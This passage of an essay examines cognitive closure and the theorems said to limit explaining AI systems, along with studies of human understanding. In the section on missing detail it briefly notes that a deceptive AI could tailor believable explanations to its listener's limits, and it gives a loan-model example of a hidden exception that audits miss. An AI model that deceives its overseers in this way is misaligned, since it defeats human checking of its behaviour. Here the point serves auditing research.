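- **Inference** lets scientists go beyond what they observe, as they did with molecules. But they infer only what they need to explain their observations, and McGinn holds that physical observations never require anything but physical concepts.

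He adds that bigger brains wouldn't help our descendants as long as they still formed their concepts from perception and introspection. The obstacle he describes is therefore a serious candidate for a fixed limit. More time or memory would reduce most of the obstacles in earlier cases, such as the length of a proof, but not this one.

But the argument has gaps. To support his claim about observation, McGinn mostly asks readers to imagine a suitable property and predicts that they will fail. People in 1650 would also have failed to imagine Newton's explanation of how the planets move. In his argument about inference, he considers only physical evidence, but researchers can also ask people what they are experiencing while recording their brain activity, and then look for a theory that explains why the two go together. McGinn doesn't clearly rule out such a theory.

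He also concedes that mathematical concepts don't seem to come from either perception or introspection, and that a mind that formed all its concepts that way might solve the problem easily. He thinks such a mind would be very different from ours. But the concession weakens his argument, because people already form some concepts this way, and he doesn't show that they could never form the one they need.

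In the seventeenth century, John Locke argued that people could never have a true science of matter, or know what solidity ultimately is, because perception constrains our ideas of matter so tightly. McGinn accepts that Locke now looks wrong, which should worry him because his own reasoning is very similar to Locke's.

### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch defends the opposite view in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*. He argues that people are "universal explainers", who can understand anything that anyone can explain. His argument, which he directs at Rees, runs roughly as follows:

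1. A universal computer can run any program that any other computer can run, if it has enough memory and time.
2. Human brains are already universal in this sense.
3. Another intelligence could therefore surpass us only in speed and memory, and people can extend both with aids. Deutsch quotes a remark of Einstein's, "My pencil and I are more clever than I."
4. Anyone who says that a difference in kind would still remain is saying that part of the world has no explanation, which is no better than believing in the supernatural.

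Deutsch also guesses that any true AI would be a universal explainer. If so, people could in principle understand every explanation an AI found.

Step 4 of Deutsch's argument doesn't refute McGinn, who believes that consciousness has an explanation as natural as the one for how the liver produces bile. McGinn distinguishes *absolute* closure, where no possible mind could solve a problem, from *relative* closure, where some minds could and others couldn't. A truth closed only to humans still has an explanation. Deutsch can dismiss that possibility only if he has already shown, in his first three steps, that all minds can solve the same problems.

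Those steps depend on the comparison with computers, which is weaker than it looks because a universal computer has unlimited memory and time, while every brain and real machine has a finite amount. Deutsch's defenders reply that people can build more memory whenever they need it. This answers the objection in most cases, but not for an explanation so long that nobody could ever build enough memory to hold it.

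Such explanations may not exist, because people can often understand something without computing it. In an online discussion of Deutsch's book, one commenter gave the example of the Ackermann function, a short rule that produces enormous numbers from small ones. He chose its value for 5 and 5, but even the value for 4 and 3, which is 2 to the power of 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶, minus 3, has far more digits than there are atoms in the observable universe. Nobody could write it out, but anyone who knows the formula can work out that it ends in 3. The exponent is a multiple of 4, so the power of 2 ends in 6, and subtracting 3 leaves a last digit of 3.

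A computer is also universal only because its owner can load any program into it. Nobody can wipe a brain and load a new program, so people have to learn. Fodor made a similar point in 1983 against psychologists who thought that learners build their minds out of simple associations. Logicians had shown how to construct any computation from a few basic operations, but Fodor argued that this doesn't mean a learner could construct it from experience. By the same reasoning, a human brain might be physically able to have the thoughts needed to understand something, even though no possible lesson would produce them.

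People also differ greatly in what they manage to learn, which is awkward for Deutsch's theory because it treats universality as all or nothing. Either every adult could understand quantum theory if they never aged and had a computer, or there is a sharp line between those who could and those who couldn't. Deutsch's defenders can accept the first option and say that people differ only in speed, memory and interest. That is possible, but testing it would take longer than a human lifetime.

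### The child who follows the rules

Even someone who could run every program might not understand what the programs do. Boolean operations, the basic steps inside a computer, are simple enough for a small child to carry out. Suppose she has two cards, each marked 0 or 1, and follows two rules to write two digits. The left digit is 1 if both cards show 1, and otherwise 0. The right digit is 1 if the cards differ, and otherwise 0. If both cards show 1, she writes 10, which is how computers write the number two, so she has added one and one, perhaps without knowing that she was adding.

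A person with enough rules and paper could carry out any computation. A commenter in the same online discussion used this point against Deutsch. He wrote that he could have learned to follow Boolean operations in kindergarten, so no computation would have been beyond him. But he would not have known why he was doing them or how they related to anything else, and he could not have worked out a rule again if he had forgotten it.

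He seems right. The child is like a pupil who confirms a multiplication on a calculator without knowing why the method works. Another participant objected that Deutsch doesn't treat computing and explaining as the same ability. That is a fair reading, because Deutsch mentions that there may be several levels between them. But it leaves his argument incomplete, because if explaining requires more than computing, he cannot infer from the universality of computers that people can explain everything. Deutsch writes only that he knows of no plausible argument for separate levels and so "tentatively" assumes there are none.

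The example doesn't support closure either, because the child grows up. The commenter thought that in high school he could have followed the physics that would have meant nothing to him in kindergarten. McGinn suggests we might be like five-year-olds trying to understand relativity, but some five-year-olds become physicists. Teaching explains part of that change, and brain growth explains the rest. Adults can't expect their brains to grow in the same way, though the commenter allowed that added hardware might one day have a similar effect. He wrote that if engineers added it so gradually that he came to think with it, his future self might understand anything. If such hardware would remove a limit, that limit is not fixed.

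### Having a theory without grasping it

Both sides speak of what people can "understand", and Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, argue that the word has misled McGinn. People are *representationally* closed to something if they could never produce a true theory of it. They are *psychologically* closed if they could never get an intuitive grasp of the true theory, even with the theory in front of them. The two can come apart:

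| | People can grasp a theory intuitively | People cannot grasp the true theory intuitively |
|---|---|---|
| **They can find the true theory** | The Earth goes round the Sun | Quantum superposition, perhaps |
| **They cannot find the true theory** | A false theory satisfies them, as McGinn thinks existing theories of consciousness satisfy some philosophers | Consciousness, according to McGinn |

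In quantum superposition, a particle can in some sense be in two places at once. Perhaps nobody will ever be able to picture this, but physicists can use Schrödinger's equation, the basic law of quantum mechanics, to describe accurately how such particles behave. If the theory is true, they know how the world works in this respect, whether or not it makes intuitive sense to them.

McGinn argues that people can't find the true theory of consciousness. Vlerick and Boudry object that his evidence is mostly about how baffling the subject feels. In a later book, McGinn writes that "the head spins in theoretical disarray". Bafflement is poor evidence that a theory is out of reach, because people once found it absurd that the Earth moves or that invisible organisms cause disease. A feeling of understanding doesn't show that a theory is true either, since Ptolemy's astronomy, with the Earth at the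 centre, made sense to people for centuries.

This is a good objection to much of what McGinn wrote, but not all of it. In his 1989 argument about how people form concepts, he does try to show that the theory itself is out of reach. Vlerick and Boudry also acknowledge in a footnote that they have shown only that his argument for closure fails, not that the human mind is open to everything.

Their example also makes the loss of intuition look less serious than it can be. A physicist who can't picture superposition can still explain an experiment's result and predict the next one, so she understands quantum mechanics in most of the ways that matter to her work. Mathematicians are worse off with the 200-terabyte computer proof about colouring the whole numbers red and blue. They know that the colouring becomes impossible at 7,825, but the only reason anyone can give is that a program ruled out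 every case. They lack an insightful explanation as well as a mental picture. In Vlerick and Boudry's terms, understanding a subject takes a connected web of true beliefs about it, and a single verified theorem is not enough.

### Brains with tools and colleagues

Boudry, Vlerick and Edis extend the reply to closure in general. They accept that a single unaided brain has severe limits, but think this is beside the point because people hardly ever do science that way. Scientists detect ultraviolet light with instruments, store their results in writing, and use computers to model the climate. They also rely on one another. Physicists as a community understand everything that went into discovering the Higgs boson, though probably no single physicist does.

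People can combine such aids in endless ways, and nobody knows what they will invent next. Boudry and colleagues illustrate the danger of ruling anything out by imagining aliens who visited the Earth 40,000 years ago. The aliens notice that human brains evolved to deal with medium-sized objects moving slowly in weak gravity, and conclude that humans will never understand curved space-time. Human brains have changed little since then, but people now use the theory of curved space-time in satellite navigation.

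Boudry and colleagues expect any limit to be more like a swamp than a wall. Each advance would take more money, equipment and people than the last, but there would be no definite point at which progress became impossible. Such a limit would be partly social, since how far people got would depend on how much they chose to commit.

They are fairly hopeful about intuition too. Physics students first picture an atom as a small solar system, then learn where that picture fails and move on to a better one. The solar system was also hard to accept at first, and Newton made it easier by comparing a planet to a cannonball fired from a high mountain. After years of working with quantum mechanics, experts often sense that an answer is wrong before they calculate it, even if they can't say how. Their intuition improves, though they still need the mathematics and may never have a complete intuitive grasp.

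A defender of closure can reply that aids deliver results but may not deliver insight. An ultraviolet camera, for example, shows ultraviolet light as ordinary colours, so the user learns where the light is but still doesn't see it. Instruments have to translate what they detect into a form that people can already take in. If some truth could not be fully translated, people would get a correct answer that they could use but not understand. A proof checker gives them such an answer when it accepts a proof that nobody can follow. Adding colleagues may not help, because each could understand one part while nobody understood how the parts fit together.

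This is the mysterians' best reply, and it fits some of Boudry and colleagues' own examples. A climate model does calculations that no scientist could do, and the scientist using it may not know why it predicts a drought in one region and not another. But other aids change how people think. A pupil who learns what the digits in 268 stand for can see why long multiplication works, which would be much harder with Roman numerals. The experts' feel for quantum mechanics came from years of using its mathematics. The reply therefore shows that an aid can leave people without insight, but not that every aid must.

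The reply about colleagues depends on whether a group can understand something that none of its members does. The philosopher Daniel Dennett thinks it can, and attributes resistance to the idea to a prejudice in favour of the lone genius. A reasonable test is whether the group can explain the result, predict from it and use it in new cases. A team of physicists who question one another can often do this, but thirty people cannot if each has read a separate part of a proof and they have never spoken.

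### What would count against each side

McGinn's claim about consciousness could be refuted by a theory that explained how the brain produces experience and removed the sense of mystery. Pinker, who thinks McGinn is probably right, has said that an unborn genius could demolish this view with a new idea. The general thesis that at least one truth is beyond human understanding is much harder to refute, because whenever scientists solve one mystery, a defender can point to another that remains unsolved.

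The clearest evidence against Deutsch would come from another intelligence that had an explanation people could not learn. It would have to show that the explanation was real, for instance by predicting things nobody else could, and teach it to others of its kind. If it then failed to teach people, whatever aids they used and however long they tried, his view would look doubtful. He could still answer that the lessons were bad, or that people needed more time, since they can't tell a truth they will never grasp from one they haven't grasped yet.

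Boudry and colleagues would require the mysterians to show that no possible combination of aids would bring people any closer to a solution. This standard is very demanding, but anyone who claims a fixed limit has to meet it. Boudry and colleagues are only partly right that McGinn contradicts himself. They argue that he would need to know a good deal about consciousness to show that our minds can't explain it, but he could know something about the explanation without having it, just as a detective can know that a thief was left-handed without knowing who he is.

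He later tried to supply this kind of knowledge. He conjectured that people understand things only by breaking them into simple elements and finding the laws by which these combine, and that consciousness can't be explained this way. The mysterians would meet the standard if psychologists confirmed that all human thought works like this and someone proved that no explanation of consciousness could take that form, even with aids. According to Boudry and colleagues, the conjecture currently has little connection with research on how people think. Mathematicians have proved some limits that no aid could remove, but those apply to every reasoner, not only humans.

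## What impossibility theorems prove about explaining AI

A theorem can establish a fixed limit, and several writers have used theorems to argue that people can never fully explain AI systems. Most of these theorems are correct, but they often concern all possible systems, the hardest cases or perfect accuracy. Someone trying to understand one particular network may need much less.

### No procedure for every program

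In his 1951 doctoral dissertation, Henry Rice proved that no general procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether what the program computes has a given nontrivial property. A property is trivial if every program has it or none does. The theorem covers properties that depend only on what a program computes, not on how it is written.

Suppose a procedure could tell whether any given program squares numbers. For any program A, we can write a program T that runs A and then outputs the square of whatever number the user typed in. If A finishes, T squares numbers. If A runs for ever, T never outputs anything. We could then use the procedure's answer about T to determine whether A finishes. But Alan Turing proved that no procedure can determine this for every program, so the supposed procedure can't exist.

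A proof that no single method can explain every program does not show that there is any particular program nobody can understand. Anyone who reads a one-line program that multiplies a number by itself can see that it squares numbers.

Rice's theorem also doesn't apply to many neural networks. A lender's network takes a fixed number of inputs and performs a fixed number of calculations, so it always finishes. If each input has only finitely many possible values, someone could answer any question about the network's behaviour by trying every combination. Ten yes-or-no inputs would take 1,024 runs, but a black-and-white picture of 28 by 28 pixels would take about 10²³⁶, which no computer could complete. A cleverer method might avoid most of those runs, and Rice's theorem doesn't rule one out. The theorem is more relevant to an AI agent that writes and runs its own programs.

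Programmers have found ways around Rice's theorem for ordinary software. Some programming languages accept only programs written in a form that prevents certain errors. Programmers can also supply a proof with a program, or use tools that catch many bugs but not all. They can often write programs that people can check, even though nobody can check every possible program.

### Rules with no short description

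Another argument is based on counting the possible decision rules. For example, a lender's form with ten yes-or-no questions can be filled in 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways. A decision rule must accept or refuse each completed form, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules.

A computer would store each description as a string of 0s and 1s, called bits. There is one description with no bits, two with one bit, four with two bits, and so on, which makes 2¹⁰⁰⁰ − 1 descriptions shorter than 1,000 bits. Each describes at most one rule, so fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of the 2¹⁰²⁴ rules, or one in 16,777,216, have a description that short.

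For almost every possible rule, no exact description is much shorter than a list of all 1,024 decisions. No future tool or intelligence could change this, so the limit is fixed. But it applies to machines as much as to people, and it concerns rules picked at random from all possible rules. "Accept anyone who answers yes at least six times" is a rare exception, and is much more like a rule a lender would use.

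Trained networks are exceptions too, at least in part. If a rule had no pattern, seeing 1,000 of its 1,024 decisions would reveal nothing about the other 24. A network that learns from some cases and then does well on new ones must therefore have picked up a pattern, though the pattern could still be far too long for anyone to learn. A language model also stores many facts, such as people's birthdays, that nobody can shorten much, but a long list of birthdays is understandable even if nobody can memorise it.

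Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, applies similar reasoning to explanations, which he defines as functions that approximate the model and are simple enough for people to interpret. He measures a function's complexity by the length of the shortest program that computes it (its Kolmogorov complexity). His main theorem is that if an explanation is simpler than the model by more than a small constant, the two must give different answers for at least one input.

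If an explanation with a shorter program than the model's shortest agreed with the model on every input, its program would also compute the model, which is a contradiction. This proves only that a simpler explanation must differ from the model on at least one input. A model that takes 30 yes-or-no values has about a billion possible inputs, and a much simpler explanation might be right about all but one of them.

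Rao derives a "trilemma" for regulators from this theorem, arguing that they cannot have unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can understand and negligible error all at once. His proof relies on worst-case error, the largest error for any single input. If a model only answers yes or no, an explanation that gets even one answer wrong has the largest possible worst-case error. The trilemma does not rule out an explanation that is wrong once in a billion cases, which could satisfy a regulator who cared about average error.

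Another of Rao's theorems is more encouraging because it accounts for structure in the data. A model might receive 1,000 measurements that vary in only about ten independent ways, as the pixels in photographs of one face change together when the head turns. If the model's output changes gradually as its inputs change, the length of a sufficient explanation depends on the number of independent ways the data vary, not the number of measurements. For an average error of a tenth, his formula gives roughly 10¹⁰ pieces instead of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, leaving out constants. Ten billion pieces is still too many for a person to follow, but the formula gives only an upper limit, and a good explanation may need far fewer.

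The length of the shortest program is also a poor measure of how hard something is to understand. A few lines of code can produce digits that look random to any reader, and a clear textbook is easier to understand than cryptic notes even though it is longer. Rao treats human understanding as limited to a fixed number of bits, but people can work on paper, learn new concepts and divide up the work.

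He suggests that Article 13 of the EU's AI Act may be impossible to satisfy because it requires both accuracy and transparency. But a hospital can interpret an output and use it properly without a simple, error-free copy of the whole model. His practical advice is better than this criticism. He wants regulators to state how much error they will accept in an explanation and to ask for different explanations for different purposes.

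### Proofs too long to write down

In 1936 Kurt Gödel showed that some theorems have short proofs from one set of axioms but only enormously long proofs from a weaker set. This is his *speed-up theorem*. The standard example uses Peano arithmetic, a set of axioms for the whole numbers, and a googolplex, which is 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros. Gödel had found a way to write statements about proofs as statements about numbers, so logicians can construct this one:

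> This statement has no proof in Peano arithmetic shorter than a googolplex symbols.

The statement "This statement has no proof in Peano arithmetic with fewer than a googolplex symbols" is true if the axioms of Peano arithmetic are consistent. If it had such a proof, it would be false, and Peano arithmetic would have proved something that a direct check could refute. The statement also has a proof in Peano arithmetic, because one could in principle list every string of fewer than a googolplex symbols and confirm that none proves it. But every proof of it has at least a googolplex symbols, and the observable universe doesn't have enough atoms to write one down.

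Yet a reader who followed the last paragraph knows why the statement is true. The short argument works because it assumes that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which Peano arithmetic itself cannot prove. A proof's length therefore depends on which axioms people accept, and adding an axiom can make an impossible proof easy.

New axioms don't shorten every proof. For any consistent set of axioms that includes basic arithmetic and that a computer can list, any limit on proof length that can be calculated from a theorem's length is too short for some theorems. If one worked for every theorem, a computer could decide whether any statement was a theorem by searching all the proofs up to that length, which is impossible. This constraint is fixed for each set of axioms.

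Gödel's statement, which has no formal proof shorter than a googolplex of symbols, doesn't show that machines will leave people behind, because a machine can't write that many symbols either. A theorem would set a limit for humans in particular if its shortest proof were short enough for a computer but too long for people. Logicians can construct such a theorem by replacing the googolplex with a trillion, which a computer might manage, though people can still use the short argument to understand why the statement is true. Nobody has shown that the Riemann hypothesis is such a theorem.

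### Searching for a circuit

To explain one ability of a network, researchers often look for a circuit, a small group of neurons that can do the task without the others. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied how hard this search is for a computer. In one version of the problem, the computer receives a network, one input and a size limit, such as ten neurons. It must find a circuit within the limit that gives the same output as the whole network, or report that there is none.

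A network with 1,000 neurons contains about 2.6 × 10²³ groups of ten, too many to try one by one. Adolfi and colleagues proved that the problem is *NP-hard*, which means that a fast method that always solved it would also give fast solutions to a huge family of other problems. Nobody has found a fast method for those problems despite decades of trying. A method counts as fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it, so the result rules out a fast method only if they are right.

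The researchers also showed that the search stays hard in networks with few layers, and that no fast method can always find a circuit close to the smallest size. The search is even harder if the circuit must match the network on every possible input. They think this difficulty partly explains "interpretability illusions", in which a circuit matches the network on the tested examples but not on others.

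These results concern the worst case, so a method fails if it is slow on some networks, even strange ones that no one would train. The theorems cover multi-layer perceptrons, a simple kind of network that also forms part of language models. They limit how quickly anyone, including an AI system, can find a circuit, but they don't show that people would struggle to understand it afterwards. Someone given a circuit for one input can check it with a single run.

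Adolfi and colleagues also found useful searches that are fast. One finds neurons that fire for every example in one set and for none in another, much as researchers do when they look for a neuron that detects cats. Another finds a circuit that works and contains at least one neuron it needs. One simple way is to remove neurons one at a time until the output changes, then restore the last one. For 1,000 neurons, this takes at most about 1,000 runs. The circuit may still contain many useless neurons, but Adolfi and colleagues suggest that popular automated methods get interesting results partly because they suit this easier problem.

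Even the hard searches may be manageable in practice. The researchers proved that some of them, including the search for a circuit that matches the network on a single input, can be translated into standard logic puzzles, many of which existing software solves reasonably well. They also accept that real networks might have a structure that makes circuits easier to find, though they wrote in 2025 that the evidence so far "speaks against this". Cammarata's later evidence of readable neurons is some reason for optimism, but knowing what each neuron does may not make it easy to find the ones that form a circuit.

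Later researchers have kept looking for what is feasible. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) examines when people can efficiently obtain explanations for ensembles, which combine several models. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) studies automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees. A proof that the general problem is hard can help with such work by giving researchers a reason to look for special cases or accept a circuit that isn't the smallest.

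### What a list of reasons leaves out

Many explanation programs give each input a share of the credit for a model's output. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues examined such methods, including the popular SHAP and Integrated Gradients, in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022). Their co-author Been Kim later worked on the AlphaZero experiment.

The theorem covers methods that are both *complete* and *linear*. A method is complete if the shares add up to the difference between the model's output for this person and its average output for a baseline, such as the people in the training data. It is linear if, whenever the model adds up a separate contribution from each input, each input's share depends only on that input's contribution.

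Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, from the shares alone, you can't reliably tell how a model would respond if an input changed, when the shares come from a method with both properties. Any way of reading the shares that has to work for every model in a reasonably rich class can do no better than random guessing.

A small invented example shows why. Suppose that two models score loan applicants on income alone, and the baseline is a person with no income:

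| Income | Model A's score | Model B's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 49,000 | 59 | 61 |
| 50,000 | 60 | 60 |
| 51,000 | 61 | 59 |

An applicant who earns 50,000 gets 60 points from either model, 40 more than the baseline. Income is the only input, so a complete method must give it a share of 40 in both cases. But a pay rise would increase her score under model A and reduce it under model B, and she can't tell from the 40 which model scored her.

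The theorem requires a class of models rich enough to include pairs like this, such as ordinary neural networks. It doesn't apply to a model that multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds the results, and most attribution methods describe such models correctly. Someone who knows more about the model than its shares may also do better than guessing. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found that these methods can fail in experiments on eight standard datasets of tables and images, so the problem is not confined to strange models.

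The paper recommends a simple remedy, running the model again with the input changed. Answering the applicant's question takes one extra run, with the income set to 51,000. The theorem shows that a popular kind of explanation can't answer certain questions, but people can still answer them by rerunning the model. It also supports the Luxembourg judges' suggestion that a company might tell a customer how different data would have changed her result.

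### Yampolskiy's argument

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019) draws a much bolder conclusion from impossibility results. In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, he argues that advanced AI systems will be unable to explain some of their decisions accurately, and that people will be unable to understand some of the accurate explanations. He requires an explanation to be "both 100% accurate and comprehensible".

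He begins with a network that uses 100 facts about a loan applicant. The applicant would learn nothing useful from a full list of the facts and the network's weights. An explanation of only the one or two most important facts would be inaccurate, because the other 98 or so also contributed. He concludes that a nontrivial explanation can be accurate or comprehensible, but not both.

A prediction can have a short, accurate explanation when a few facts are enough to determine it. For example, the three-rule model for predicting rearrest predicts that a 19-year-old man will be arrested whatever his record, so "He is a 19-year-old man" is a completely accurate explanation of that prediction. Adolfi and colleagues call such facts "sufficient reasons" and prove that finding the smallest set can be hard even in a network with one hidden layer. Some decisions may have no short sufficient reason because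 they depend on the small effects of dozens of facts. Whether a particular decision has one depends on the model and the person.

Yampolskiy next compares explaining a decision to lossless file compression. Here the counting argument does support him, since some files can't be compressed and some decision rules have no shorter exact description. But he also needs to show that advanced AI systems will use such rules. He argues that a system limited to explainable decisions would have to give up better ones. That may be true of some tasks, but no theorem establishes how often the best decision is explainable, and Rudin's readable models were as accurate as black-box models on several tabular datasets.

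Yampolskiy also appeals to Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. For any consistent set of axioms that a computer can list and is strong enough for arithmetic, some true statements about whole numbers have no proof from those axioms. He compares decisions to mathematical statements and explanations to proofs, and concludes that some decisions have no explanation.

This step fails because a program that refuses a loan has completed a finite calculation, and a record of the steps proves that it gives that output for that applicant. The record may be too long to help anyone, but it exists. A broader claim, such as that refusing the applicant was the best decision, may have no proof, but then an AI system couldn't have proved it from the same axioms either. Yampolskiy himself says that his matching may not preserve what the decisions mean.

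He says that another AI system asking for an explanation would face the same problem, so his argument up to this point isn't specific to humans. To argue that people are worse off, he predicts that we will be unable to understand any concept that requires an IQ above 250, because nobody has ever scored that high. He adds that people can hold about seven items in short-term memory, while a machine might hold a trillion. He expects that a superintelligence would have to simplify its explanations for us, as adults do when they tell small children where babies come from.

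No theorem supports this step. Yampolskiy mentions that simple machines can't recognise some patterns that more complex ones can. For example, a machine with a fixed number of internal states can't check whether brackets match if they can be nested to any depth. But a person with enough paper can, and Yampolskiy concedes that with unlimited time people would in theory be in the same class as a superintelligence. He is therefore predicting what people will fail to understand in practice. The prediction could be right, but it rests on the same uncertain comparisons with children that philosophers use to defend cognitive closure.

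He also repeats an older argument with a similar weakness. He reasons that a human mind has a finite number of possible states, so it can't fully understand a mind with many more. This shows that nobody could hold a separate thought for every state of the larger mind. But engineers understand how laptops work without thinking about every possible state of a laptop's memory.

### When the missing detail matters

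Yampolskiy has a good reason to demand complete accuracy, even though the demand looks excessive. An approximate explanation leaves something out, and the omitted part may be what someone needs to know.

Suppose a loan model has 30 yes-or-no inputs and accepts anyone with at least 20 yeses. A dishonest programmer has added one exception, a secret combination with only 12 yeses that the model also accepts. An explanation that omits the exception is right for all but one of the 1,073,741,824 possible applications. An auditor who tried a million different applications at random would have less than one chance in 1,000 of finding it. The programmer's friends could get loans by submitting that combination.

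Several of the theorems strengthen this worry. Rao's theorem shows that an explanation much simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere, but the proof doesn't show where. Adolfi and colleagues' results suggest that an explanation can pass every test on known examples and still fail elsewhere. Rice's theorem rules out a general detector that would find every hidden behaviour in every program. A deceptive AI system could also exploit approximation. Yampolskiy warns that it could tailor believable explanations to the limitations of the person it was talking to.

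But the full explanation of the loan model would be only slightly longer than the approximate one. It is "at least 20 yeses, or this combination", followed by 30 digits, and anyone could understand it. The auditor's difficulty is finding the exception. The example is a strong reason to distrust approximate explanations, but it doesn't show that the accurate one is beyond human understanding.

How much accuracy people need also depends on their question. A refused applicant mostly wants to know about cases like hers, and Rao proves that the best explanation of a given complexity can be at least as accurate for a small group of similar cases as for all cases together. She may not care about a secret combination that she would never have entered. But an auditor checking for fraud mainly wants to find such combinations, so she would learn almost nothing from hearing that the explanation is right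 99.9999999 per cent of the time.

The inspector would do better with a model whose form lets her rule out exceptions. In the three-rule model, she can read every rule and see that there is no fourth. For a larger model, she might accept a proof that no application with fewer than 20 yeses can succeed, even if she didn't understand the rest of the model. Nobody can yet prove anything like that about the important behaviours of a large language model, so an inspector who relies on an approximate explanation of such a model may miss the behaviour she is looking for.

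## How to test whether a limit is fixed or social

Theorems settle very few disputes about what people can understand. In most cases, one person has to study the system and another has to check whether the first has understood it, because people are poor judges of their own understanding.

### Ways to measure understanding

Researchers often ask people to predict what a model will do. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) measures an explanation by how much it improves these predictions. The measure is the share of new cases that people predict correctly with the explanation, minus the share they predict correctly without it. If people predict 75 per cent of a lender's decisions with an explanation and 60 per cent without, the explanation has added 15 percentage points. The other 60 come from what people already knew about lending, or from luck.

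People can get better at predicting a model and worse at spotting its mistakes, though someone who understands the model should be able to do both. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, 2018) describes experiments in which 3,800 participants worked with models that behaved identically. People predicted a model best when it used few inputs and they could see how it worked. But seeing how it worked made them worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

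Transfer, which means using an idea in a new case, is a harder test. In the 1690s Isaac Newton had to say which was most likely: at least one six from six dice, at least two from twelve, or at least three from eighteen. He correctly chose the first. The chances are about 67, 62 and 60 per cent. But according to *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil, 2026), his reasoning would have given wrong answers to slightly different problems. A correct reason has to depend on how likely a six is, because the ranking can change. If the dice are loaded to land on six a quarter of the time, at least two sixes from twelve dice is more likely (84 per cent) than at least one from six (82 per cent).

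Investigators can also ask people to explain the model to someone else. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed 200 people graphs that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes, with highlights on the parts it had supposedly used. After 20 practice rounds, participants predicted the AI's answers for 20 new graphs. Some predicted accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked which one the AI had used. Even when the highlights were fully correct, only some participants did much better than chance.

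*Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026) warns that multiple-choice questions can overstate understanding, because people can guess an answer or recognise one they could not have produced. Tests on people are also slow and expensive, so some researchers use language models as substitutes. But a model can find the answer without using the explanation, as the title of *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns. If it does, its high score is no evidence that a person would learn anything from the explanation.

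### The illusion of explanatory depth

*Understanding, fast and shallow* describes a 2002 study in which the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate, from 1 to 7, how well they understood 48 things, such as zips and can openers. Participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of the items, answered a question that required knowing how each one worked, and read an expert's account. When they rated their understanding again, they gave lower scores. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the *illusion of explanatory depth*. It was stronger for how things work than for facts such as capital cities or procedures such as cooking pasta.

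Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, found the same illusion with AI. They asked 40 supervised participants and 107 online workers to study a model that predicted whether borrowers would default. A shaded table showed how much each fact about a borrower had raised or lowered the prediction. Participants then answered eight questions about what the model would predict. The supervised group averaged 2.85 correct answers and the online group 2.66, compared with 1.86 for random guessing.

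By the end, 63 per cent of the supervised group and 72 per cent of the online group rated their understanding lower than they had after exploring the table. Writing an explanation was enough to lower ratings significantly in the supervised group, but most of the online workers who changed their minds did so only after seeing their test results. Asking people to explain something to themselves may therefore work only if they make an effort.

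Asking an AI system for help can make the illusion worse. In an experiment with 102 students, *Overconfidence without Understanding* compared students who got explanations from a chatbot with others who read the same texts directly. The chatbot group wrote less accurate explanations, and their self-ratings fell the most after writing them. A mathematician who asks Claude about a passage in the Riemann proof may likewise overestimate how well they understand it.

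Shiffrin and colleagues argue that scientists also have such illusions, especially when a model predicts so well that they assume they know why. Heck's reply, *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding* (2026), recommends treating every explanation as provisional and registering predictions before an experiment. An investigator who writes down in advance what would count as failing to understand can't relax the standard afterwards.

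### How rarely researchers test people

Researchers who claim to make AI understandable seldom test that claim on people. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025), Suh, Hurley and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory searched a large database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 had phrases such as "user evaluation" or "human feedback" in their titles or abstracts. The team read those 253 and found that 128, or 0.7 per cent of the total, had tested a method on people. Suh had expected 30 or 40 per cent. The laboratory's news article, *Study finds explainable AI often isn't tested on humans*, gives the number as 126 rather than 128.

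The true share is probably higher, because the team counted the other 18,001 papers as untested without reading them. Their search terms also left out "user study", a common name for this kind of test. The search would have missed Chromik and colleagues' paper, which reports tests on 147 people, because its abstract contains none of those terms. An earlier review of 300 papers from leading AI conferences found that one in five had tested with users.

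Some of the 128 tests were also weak. Thirteen papers didn't report how many people took part, and many measured little more than whether participants said they found the method explainable. People tend to overestimate how well they understand things (the illusion of explanatory depth), so a "yes" is very weak evidence that they understood.

Stricter tests can produce disappointing results. AIhub describes one in which fraud analysts made no better decisions with three popular kinds of explanation than with the model's prediction alone. But without such tests, neither a company nor a sceptic can show whether the company's explanations work.

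### Change the reader

Comparing the cases suggests five tests for telling a fixed limit from a social one, though these are not an established procedure. In four of the tests, an investigator changes a possible obstacle to understanding and then measures understanding again. In the fifth, the investigator looks for a proof that no change would help.

A researcher might begin by training the readers, replacing them with specialists, or giving the problem to a group. If this leads to understanding, the original readers lacked training or colleagues, and both obstacles are social. For example, chess grandmasters got better at solving puzzles after studying AlphaZero's moves, although they may have just got used to the puzzles.

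New readers may also be more confident without understanding more. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) reports that experts tend to trust their own judgements more than non-experts do. VentureBeat's *Even experts are too quick to rely on AI explanations, study finds* (2021) reports that experts, too, can rely on AI explanations too readily. A group can also mislead an investigator. Thirty people could answer questions about a long proof by passing each one to whoever had read the relevant pages. The investigator should therefore also ask how the parts fit together, such as why the proof would fail without a particular chapter.

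### Change the aids and the time

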